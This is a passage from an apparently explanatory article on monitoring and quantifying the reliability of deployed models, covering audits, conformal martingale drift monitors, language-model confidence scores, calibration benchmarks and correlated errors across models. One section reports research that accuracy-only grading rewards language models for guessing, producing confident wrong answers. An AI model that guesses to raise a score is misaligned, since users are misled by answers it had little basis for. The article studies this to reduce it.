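The assertions also caught errors that a check for low confidence would have missed. In the video task, some of the errors were at the 94th percentile of the model's confidence. (A car that the model missed has no confidence of its own, so for those errors the researchers averaged the confidence from neighbouring frames.)

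Before the Tempe crash, the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. A check for rapid changes in an object's class could have raised an alarm while there were still seconds left to act. The alarm would have shown that the prediction of her path was unreliable, though not where she was going.

These results measure how often an alert is right, not what share of all errors the assertions catch. A model that made the same mistake in every frame would pass a consistency check, and two sensors can miss the same object. Assertions work best for limits that engineers already suspect, but they can also catch a possibility no one had thought of if it happens to make the outputs inconsistent.

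### Estimating what remains unseen

Unlike a search for errors, a random audit directly estimates how many errors are left. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen confident decisions and find no errors. By the 3/N rule for a record without failures, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, because a system with that error rate would pass such an audit only about 5% of the time. A system that makes a million confident decisions a day could therefore make 10,000 errors a day without contradicting the audit. The audit also does not confirm a stated confidence of 99.9%, since a system that was wrong once in 200 decisions would pass it 22% of the time.

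The bound assumes that the sample is random, the decisions are independent, the auditors recognise every error, and later decisions come from the same source. The table shows how the bound changes when some of these assumptions fail or the question is narrower.

| 300 audited decisions with no errors found | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 1% |
| Auditors notice only half of all errors | 2% |
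| Question concerns a group with 30 of the 300 decisions | 10% |
| Decisions come from 10 drives, each entirely right or entirely wrong | 26% |

Auditors sometimes make mistakes. For example, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a vehicle was not a school bus with active signals.

An operator can concentrate an audit on suspicious cases and still estimate the overall error rate if every case has a known chance of selection. If auditors check one in 10 flagged decisions and one in 1,000 of the rest, each error found in the first group represents 10 errors and each error found in the second represents 1,000. The estimate then depends heavily on a few errors among the unflagged decisions, so that group still needs a large sample.

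A log of past incidents can help to answer a different question, which is how likely the next incident is to be of a kind that nobody has seen. Suppose there are 500 incidents, of which 20 are the only examples of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

number of kinds seen once / number of incidents = 20 / 500 = 4%

We can see why by removing one incident from the log and checking whether the other 499 include another of its kind. For exactly 20 of the 500 incidents, they don't. If the incidents are independent draws from a fixed source, the next incident is about as likely to be of a new kind as a randomly removed incident is to have no match among the other 499.

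The estimate has sampling error. If another ten kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be from 1.5% to 6.5%.

The 4% is the chance per incident, so if one decision in 10,000 leads to an incident, about four decisions in a million lead to a new kind of incident. The figure doesn't indicate how harmful the new kind will be or how many kinds remain. But it gives a probability for possibilities no one has thought of, without anyone having to describe them, which a vague "something else" hypothesis in a Bayesian model could not do reliably.

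How people sort incidents into kinds also affects the estimate. It is 100% if they record the exact street and time as part of the kind, because every incident is then unique, and zero if they file everything under "perception error". People should therefore choose the categories before counting and match them to the repairs engineers would make. Missing reports also affect the estimate, and a manufacturer that learns of a crash from an online forum probably doesn't have a complete log. A new software release can introduce kinds of failure that the old log gives no information about.

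When a model's outputs are partly random, testers can learn more from a small test by measuring probabilities instead of counting failures. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to do this for language models. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful behaviour, even when it is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few tries. They then measure how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to the number expected in deployment.

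In their method, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks towards zero by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻³, the exponent has halved, so the forecast for 10,000 is 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%. A test that sampled each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have found nothing.

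Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they tested. The extrapolation assumes the same pattern continues beyond the tested range and deployment prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Users who search for harmful prompts break the second assumption. Testers also have to name the behaviour in advance, so unlike the Good–Turing estimate, the forecast does not cover kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

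## Monitoring a deployed system for harmful change

An operator who flags unfamiliar inputs and audits a random sample of decisions learns how well the system worked up to the date of the audit. Later changes in the software, inputs or outcomes can make that result out of date. The operator therefore has to keep checking, but an ordinary statistical test becomes unreliable when repeated many times.

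### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once, with a sample size chosen in advance. An operator who tests a fresh batch of cases every week has a 1 − 0.95⁵² = 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, even if nothing changes. If the operator instead tests all the data collected so far each time, the chance grows more slowly. With a standard test, it is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 37% after a hundred, and it approaches 100% as testing continues.

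The operator could run each weekly test at a stricter level, such as 0.1%, to keep the chance of a false alarm over a year near 5%. But that chance keeps rising if monitoring continues for longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, add that such corrections are too conservative when successive tests reuse the same data, because they ignore the overlap.

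### Betting that something has changed

A test martingale is a running measure of evidence against an assumption, whose expected value does not grow while the assumption holds. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the cases are not exchangeable. If they are exchangeable, every bet is fair and the gambler cannot reliably get rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence that something has changed.

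The bets are on conformal p-values, which are computed from the same scores as conformal prediction. Worse predictions get higher scores. The p-value of a new case is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. For example, if the new score is the fifth largest of 100, the p-value is about 0.05. The new score is then included in the comparison for the next case. As long as the cases are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and is independent of the earlier ones.

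Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the betting function

h(p) = 1 + e(p − 0.5)

where the gambler sets e to −1, 0 or 1 before seeing p, and then multiplies their money by h(p). Choosing −1 is a bet on small p-values, and 0 is no bet. Since a fair p-value averages 0.5, h(p) averages 1 whatever the choice.

Suppose the gambler chooses e = −1 and the system starts making unusually large errors, so that every p-value is 0.05. The money grows by a factor of 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 per case. It reaches 86 after 12 cases and 125 after 13, so an alarm set at 100 goes off at the 13th case.

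The false-alarm guarantee is that, while the assumption holds, the chance that the money *ever* reaches c is at most 1/c. The proof has the gambler stop on reaching c, which happens with probability q. Fair bets cannot raise the average final amount above 1, and the runs that reach c contribute at least qc to that average, so qc is at most 1. The bound holds however often anyone looks, so an operator can check after every case for years, and an alarm set at 100 still has at most a 1% chance of ever going off while the assumption holds.

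*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) proposed retraining a model when such a martingale passes a threshold. In one test, the martingale rose to about 10⁷⁰ after the data changed.

### Changes that come late

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure fast detection. A gambler who always bets on small p-values usually loses money while nothing is wrong. The average amount stays at 1 only because of rare lucky runs. On a typical run, the money shrinks by about 4.4% per case, so after 1,000 normal cases the gambler has about 10⁻²⁰ left. New evidence must make up that loss before it can trigger an alarm.

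Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of the standard method can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They instead start a new bet at every case, with a small stake set aside for each. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the stakes add up to no more than 1. The table applies both methods to the example, with p-values of 0.05 after the change, an alarm at 100, and stakes proportional to k⁻¹·¹, where k is the case number, as in one of their simulations.

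| Normal cases before the change | Delay with one running bet | Delay with a new bet at every case, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 cases | 19 cases |
| 1,000 | 135 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 1,230 | 47 |

In their own simulation, restarting cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. (Prinster and colleagues limit the losses differently, by spreading the money over the three values of e.)

A change can also come too early to detect, because the changed cases join the comparison group and after a while no longer look unusual. If 100 normal cases precede the change, then by the 900th changed case, nine tenths of the comparison group are changed cases and the p-values are almost back to normal.

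An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms may prefer to control the average run length, the expected number of cases before a false alarm. With an average run length of 20,000 and 1,000 decisions a day, the operator should expect a false alarm about every 20 days at worst. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas caution that a method can have a long average run length and still be quite likely to raise a false alarm early. Their method also limits this risk, so that with an average run length of 20,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 cases is at most 5%.

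### Ignoring shifts that do no harm

Exchangeability fails whenever anything changes, even for the better. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. An alarm would only waste people's time if the hospital starts to see more young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict. But staff need to know if it sees patients older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children severely ill.

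WATCH runs two martingales to tell these cases apart. The first uses only the inputs and measures how far each new input is from earlier ones. The second uses prediction errors, so it needs labels. When the first passes a threshold, the second starts to reweight the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. The combination of alarms then suggests a diagnosis.

| Input martingale | Error martingale after reweighting | Diagnosis |
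|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, such as more young adults |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting, such as much older patients |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift, such as the new microbe |

On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, a standard martingale raised alarms even though coverage had not fallen below its 90% target. WATCH avoided these alarms. But its diagnosis can be wrong when two things change together. If the microbe arrives at the same time as a group of older patients, both martingales may raise an alarm, and staff would attribute the alarms to the patients' ages.

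Prinster and colleagues also compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks a model's average loss, by measuring how many cases each needed to detect a harmful concept shift. They averaged the results over 200 runs.

| Dataset | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Loss tracking, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Loss tracking, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
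| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast under the strict limit on false alarms. With the looser criterion, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data.

The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency. Under this assumption, a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. Without it, every p-value can be uniform on its own and still depend on the one before. A gambler could then predict the next p-value and get rich even though the tested assumption is true. They found the gap while using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and published a counterexample with three observations. The correction does not affect their experiments, because bag sufficiency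 always holds under the covariate-shift assumption that WATCH tests. It matters for extending the method to data such as video, where each frame depends mostly on the one just before it.

### Tracking the loss itself

Supervised risk monitoring asks directly whether the system makes more, or more serious, mistakes than it used to. Podkopaev and Ramdas use labelled cases from before deployment to compute U, an upper confidence bound on the model's original average loss. As labelled cases arrive from deployment, they update L, a lower confidence bound on the average loss since monitoring began. The rule is to raise an alarm when

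L > U + tolerance

L must be valid at all times simultaneously, which martingale theory makes possible. The cases may drift in any way, but the loss must have a known upper limit.

Suppose a classifier misclassified 10% of 1,000 held-out cases, and the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points. A simple 95% bound adds √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 points, so the monitor raises an alarm only when L exceeds 18.9%. With 10,000 held-out cases, the bound would add only 1.2 points. A small test set before deployment therefore makes the monitor less sensitive for as long as it runs.

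The average error rate since monitoring began is also slow to reflect a late change. If the true error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes another 334 cases to pass 15%, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes another 3,334.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet on the current loss instead. After each case, the gambler multiplies their money by

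1 + λ(loss − ε)

where ε is the highest acceptable average loss and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, an error multiplies the money by 1.9 and a correct output by 0.9. At an error rate of 10% these average exactly 1, and at 30% they average 1.2. Later changes still take longer to detect, because earlier good performance reduces the money. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only recent cases, but this makes the method more sensitive to chance. In their tests, simply comparing the running average with the limit gave faster warnings, but too many were false.

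### Adding synthetic labels to a few real ones

Labels are often expensive, whereas unlabelled inputs arrive constantly. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, a paper for the conference ICML, use another model to label the rest. They then use the few true labels to correct the other model's bias. In its basic form, the estimate is

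average loss = loss on unlabelled cases by synthetic labels + (loss on labelled cases by true labels − loss on the same cases by synthetic labels)

Suppose the error rate calculated with synthetic labels is 12% on the unlabelled cases and 14% on the labelled cases, but the rate calculated with true labels on the labelled cases is 20%. The synthetic labels gave a rate 6 points too low on the labelled cases, so the corrected estimate is 12 + (20 − 14) = 18%. This estimate is unbiased however bad the labelling model is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source. A good labelling model makes the estimate less noisy, which raises the lower bound and triggers the alarm earlier. The alarm rule is the same as in supervised monitoring, except that both bounds use the new estimates. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the weight given to the synthetic labels according to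 how well they have matched the true ones.

They tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task with slowly increasing noise, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760 and supervised monitoring at about step 800. A method that used no true labels raised no alarm in the period tested.

In the language-model task, a small model answered questions from several benchmarks, and from step 200 the researchers gave it harder questions. The average loss passed the limit at step 280. Supervised monitoring raised an alarm at about step 530 and prediction-powered monitoring at about step 500. The timing of the prediction-powered alarm depended on the labelling model. It came at step 509 on average with the weakest of five labelling models and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1,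 the delay after step 280 was about a third shorter than with supervised monitoring.

In a separate check, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. The default setting in these experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with 1% in the WATCH comparison. The delays would have been longer with a 1% limit.

### Monitoring without labels

Some systems get no labels in time to be useful. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement between models in place of error. The deployed network has a Bayesian last layer, from which the monitor can sample many versions of the network that fit the training data about equally well.

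Before deployment, D3M draws a batch of familiar cases, measures how often each alternative model disagrees with the deployed model, and records the highest rate. It repeats this many times to establish a normal range. During deployment, it takes the same measurement on a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate is higher than 90% of the rates recorded before deployment.

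Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the deployed model was known to get worse.

| Inputs per batch | Heart disease | Small photographs | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% detected | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |

An older disagreement method, Detectron, did better than D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data during deployment, which privacy rules may forbid. D3M's results on heart disease also varied widely between runs. On hospital records, D3M raised few alarms while a model that predicts death within 14 days kept working well over several years, and it detected the model's decline when the researchers added patients from older age groups.

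The theory behind D3M assumes that there is no concept shift. Any method that uses only inputs needs some assumption of this kind. If the new microbe makes children sicker without changing their recorded data, such a method cannot detect the change. The deployed model must also be accurate on familiar cases. Otherwise the alternatives may already disagree with it so much that a harmful shift adds no further disagreement, and Nguyen and colleagues prove that more data do not help in this situation.

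D3M's 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a hospital that ran it weekly should expect about five false alarms a year. Martingales were designed to avoid this repeated-testing problem.

### When the decision, not the data, has become wrong

A rise in loss does not always mean that a different decision would be better. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with police districts. If calls increase equally everywhere, response times get worse, but the old boundaries may still be the best available. If calls shift from one neighbourhood to another, the boundaries may need to change.

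The RADAR method estimates the gap in expected cost between the current decision and the best alternative under present conditions. It first infers the trade-offs under which the original planners' decision would have been optimal. It then uses half of the new data to find the best decision under those trade-offs, and the other half to compare that decision with the current one. It uses separate halves because a decision will look better than it is on the data used to find it.

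In one test, a shop divided its shelf space between clothing, footwear and accessories. These are the rejection rates for the largest changes in the main results, over 50 runs.

| Test | Different items, same demand for each group | Demand moves between groups, cost barely changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the data | 100% | 66% |
| Change in the cost of the current decision | 6% | 4% |
| RADAR | 6% | 68% |

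The researchers also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which took effect in December 2011. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm at every check. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, and the police department redrew the zones in March 2019. The new plan cut workload imbalance by 43% and response times to urgent calls by 5.8%, so a better plan existed by then. The study covers one city in hindsight and doesn't establish that 2016 was the right time to act.

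RADAR makes a structural assumption of its own because it needs the correct form of the planners' objective. Several sets of trade-offs may also explain the original decision equally well. If the decision is still good enough under some of them but not others, more data on present conditions cannot determine whether it is good enough. Zheng and colleagues leave an explicit correction for repeated checks to future work.

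### Faults that raise no alarm

The methods differ in what an operator must supply, and each leaves some harmful changes undetected.

| Method | What it needs during deployment | Example of a harmful change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| WATCH | Labels | A fault already present in the calibration cases |
| Supervised monitoring | Labels | More errors in a small group, offset by fewer elsewhere |
| Prediction-powered monitoring | A few labels, many inputs and a labelling model | The same, if the average stays within the tolerance |
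| D3M | Inputs only | Concept shift |
| RADAR | Data on present conditions and the form of the objective | Harm that the objective leaves out |

Except for RADAR, these methods compare the present with the past, so they cannot detect an error that has been there all along. The flat line fitted to a parabola is wrong by 0.67 at x = 1 in both the calibration data and deployment, so its p-values are ordinary. The design of Uber's test car never included pedestrians crossing mid-block, so there was no change for a monitor to find. Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule also works with a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy, which can reveal an old error if the error is large enough to push the average past that limit.

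Recalibration can hide a new fault in the same way. If a release introduces an error and the operator recalibrates using cases from that release, the error becomes part of the new baseline. The operator should therefore compare each release with the record of the previous one before resetting the baseline.

Rare harms are difficult to detect because they barely affect an average. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the expected delay in detecting a change is longer when the change raises the average loss by less. Suppose that a system makes ordinary errors in 10% of decisions, and a new release raises the rate of a serious harm from one in a million to one in 10,000. The total error rate rises only from 10.0001% to 10.01%. Even a monitor given both rates in advance would need about 85 million decisions, on average, to collect 100-to-1 evidence of the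 change. If it counted the serious harm separately, it would need about 13,000 decisions, in which one or two such harms would occur. Operators should therefore track serious harms separately, but they can do this only for harms that someone has identified.

Late labels delay every method that relies on them. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and learns after a year whether each borrower has defaulted. A monitor that needs 116 labelled cases, as WATCH did on the medical data, would raise its alarm more than 13 months after the change, by which time the lender would have made over 1,300 more loans.

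Podkopaev and Ramdas's method keeps its false-alarm guarantee when labels arrive in delayed batches, provided the labels are representative. Early loan outcomes are not, because a borrower can default on a one-year loan in the second month but cannot successfully complete it until the twelfth. A lender who counts outcomes as they arrive will therefore overestimate the default rate at first, and should wait until the full year has passed for each group of loans.

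### Outcomes that the system's own decisions hide

Timans and colleagues assume that a label follows every decision. But a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the system's decisions determine which of its mistakes anyone can observe.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans each month. The model predicts a 5% default risk for 600 of them, who get loans, and 30% for the other 400, who do not. Both predictions are correct at first. Then the true risk falls to 5% for half of the refused applicants, perhaps because the industry they work in has recovered.

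| Group | Applicants per month | Predicted default rate | True default rate | Outcomes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 5% | 5% | 600 |
| Refused, still high risk | 200 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Refused, now low risk | 200 | 30% | 5% | 0 |

The lender now wrongly refuses 200 people a month, but its records show perfect calibration. WATCH and supervised monitoring detect no change because they receive labels only from approved applicants, for whom nothing has changed. D3M detects nothing either, because the applications look the same as before. Prediction-powered monitoring could produce synthetic labels for refused applicants, but the true labels used to correct them all come from approved applicants. Retraining on the recorded loans would not help, because those loans also went only to approved applicants.

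The lender can recover the missing information by approving a small random share of the 400 applicants it would otherwise refuse each month. Approving 5% would give it 20 trial loans a month. The model predicts that 30% of the 400 would default, but the true rate is now 17.5%. Even if both rates were known in advance, it would take about 112 trial loans, on average, to reach 100-to-1 evidence for the true rate over the predicted one. Making that many loans would take nearly six months, and the lender would then have to wait a year for the outcomes. About 3.5 of each month's trial loans would default, compared with the six that the model predicts.

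Decisions can also change an outcome instead of hiding it. Suppose a sepsis model correctly estimates a 40% risk of sepsis for each of 100 patients, and treatment prevents half of the cases. Only 20 patients develop sepsis, so the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the new model may assign similar patients a lower risk, and doctors may stop treating them. Timans and colleagues cite an argument by van Amsterdam and others that an effective model *should* change the world it predicts, so some shift in the data is a sign of success. Doctors cannot withhold treatment at random to measure the risk without treatment, so the hospital has to estimate it with another model, which may be misspecified.

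## Confidence scores in language models and agents

A classifier computes one probability for each outcome on its list, so its developers know which number to calibrate. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can word the same answer in thousands of ways, so it has no such list of outcomes. Developers use several methods to get a confidence score from it, and these methods measure different things.

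### Where the number comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model will produce exactly that text. This works best as a confidence score for one-token answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. In longer answers, the score depends on wording as well as content, because equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them. The score also depends on the temperature setting, which is why changing that setting reduced the coverage of conformal prediction sets so much. Token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

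Most early findings about these probabilities are now out of date. Pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, tended to be well calibrated because their training uses a proper scoring rule. In 2023, OpenAI reported that further training had made GPT-4's calibration worse.

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that the reply may partly reflect how the user phrased the request. In a variant called P(True), the user shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

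Agreement among repeated samples needs no access to the model's internals. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the usual measure, semantic entropy. The analyst samples several answers to one question, and a smaller model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Ten differently worded versions of "Paris" form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. Counting each wording separately would give an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3. Ten answers that split 5, 3 and 2 among three cities have a semantic entropy of 1.03.

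Developers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a statement is true. They can also have a second language model judge the answer. Both methods use information from outside the answering model, since the probe learns from labelled examples and the judge draws on its own training.

### A wrong answer that never varies

Suppose a widely copied reference work misprints a bridge's opening year as 1923 instead of 1932, and a language model has learned the error. A user asks for the year ten times and gets 1923 every time. The semantic entropy is zero, and the token probability of 1923 is close to 100%. The model will probably also state a high percentage if asked for one, and answer yes if asked whether 1923 is true. If a bridge never appears in the training text, the ten answers are likely to scatter over several years, which gives the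 user a warning.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes semantic entropy as depending only on the model's own output distribution. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of that distribution but cannot add the right year to it. The posterior over straight lines had the same limit. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly notes that semantic entropy detects only some false answers, namely confabulations, which change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

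A probe might catch the misprint if the model's activations for it differ from those for true dates, but its developers would need labels from a source without the misprint. Some developers train a probe to predict semantic entropy. Once trained, it doesn't need repeated sampling, but it still misses errors that the model gives consistently.

Stable errors are common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students had collected from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models, sampling each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those, although the two models were about equally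 accurate overall.

Ding also compared three signals on 50 of these questions with GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, stated confidence 0.21 and P(True) 0.19. The sample is too small to rank the signals, but none correlated strongly with correctness.

### How well calibrated are current models?

ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875.

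| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, one minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it could have scored 0.827 × 0.173 = 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. It actually scored 0.103, which is better, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

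The researchers conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate. They read too much into the results, because the two models' Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and a Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, but other leading models may not be. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. This pattern appears whenever stated confidence varies less than difficulty does. A model that always stated 75% confidence would look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, so calibration on one test is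 weak evidence of calibration on a test of different difficulty.

The best figures for the newest models are on how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

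Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, gave wrong answers to only 4% of the questions they failed to answer correctly. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the next lowest rate, 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy.

Models have still improved quickly. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the benchmark launched in November 2025. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so comparing scores across the two versions probably understates the improvement.

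### Grading that rewards a guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that two stages of development lead models to answer even when they are likely to be wrong.

The first stage is pretraining. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning resembles the Good–Turing estimate for new kinds of incident. They also identify a separate cause of error, misspecification, in which a model cannot represent the pattern at all.

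Later training could teach the model to decline, but most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, according to a review of influential benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined.

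Kalai and colleagues propose giving credit t for declining and stating t in the question. A model then does best by answering only if p is greater than t. Deducting L points for each error has the same effect if

L = t / (1 − t)

so 75% credit for declining is equivalent to losing three points per error. With such rubrics, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers, so the safeguard would have lowered their scores on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

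The main objection is that wrong answers do not always come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce common human misconceptions. A model that gives the misprinted year a probability of 98% will answer unless declining earns at least 98% credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of at least 49 points per error. The two-answer safeguard would not catch the misprint either. Better incentives can reduce confabulation, but a model can apply the threshold correctly only if its p is accurate.

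*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) attributes models' failure to decline to an internal mechanism. This is compatible with the argument about grading, since training for accuracy could have shaped that mechanism. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct support for the remedy. It found that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

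### Can other models supply the doubt?

A different company's model may have learned the bridge's date from a better source. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sampling other models helps, replacing ten samples from one model with two from each of five open models of similar size from different developers. Where a model's own answers were most consistent, the other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones.

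Averaged over the five models, adding this disagreement to the uncertainty score improved its ranking of right and wrong answers on all ten tasks. On SimpleQA, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method works best when a question has one correct answer, unlike summarisation, where models can disagree because there are many good summaries.

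Disagreement between models is a useful warning sign, but agreement is less reassuring because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

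*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not indicate which one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

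P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average ρ of 0.39 among nine models, from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The next table applies this figure to a vote of three models that are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. It assumes that, as on Helm, two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time.

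| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two given models both wrong | 4% | 10% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 6.7% |
| At least two right | 90% | 83% |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.2% | 4% to 6% |

The correlated column assumes that the chance of error varies across questions according to a beta distribution. With correlated errors, voting raises accuracy from 80% to 83%, instead of to 90%. Correlation affects confidence much more, since a unanimous answer is more than twenty times as likely to be wrong as it would be with independent errors.

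Kohli's own data are consistent with this. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of that quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The standard formula for the effective number of votes among k models is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

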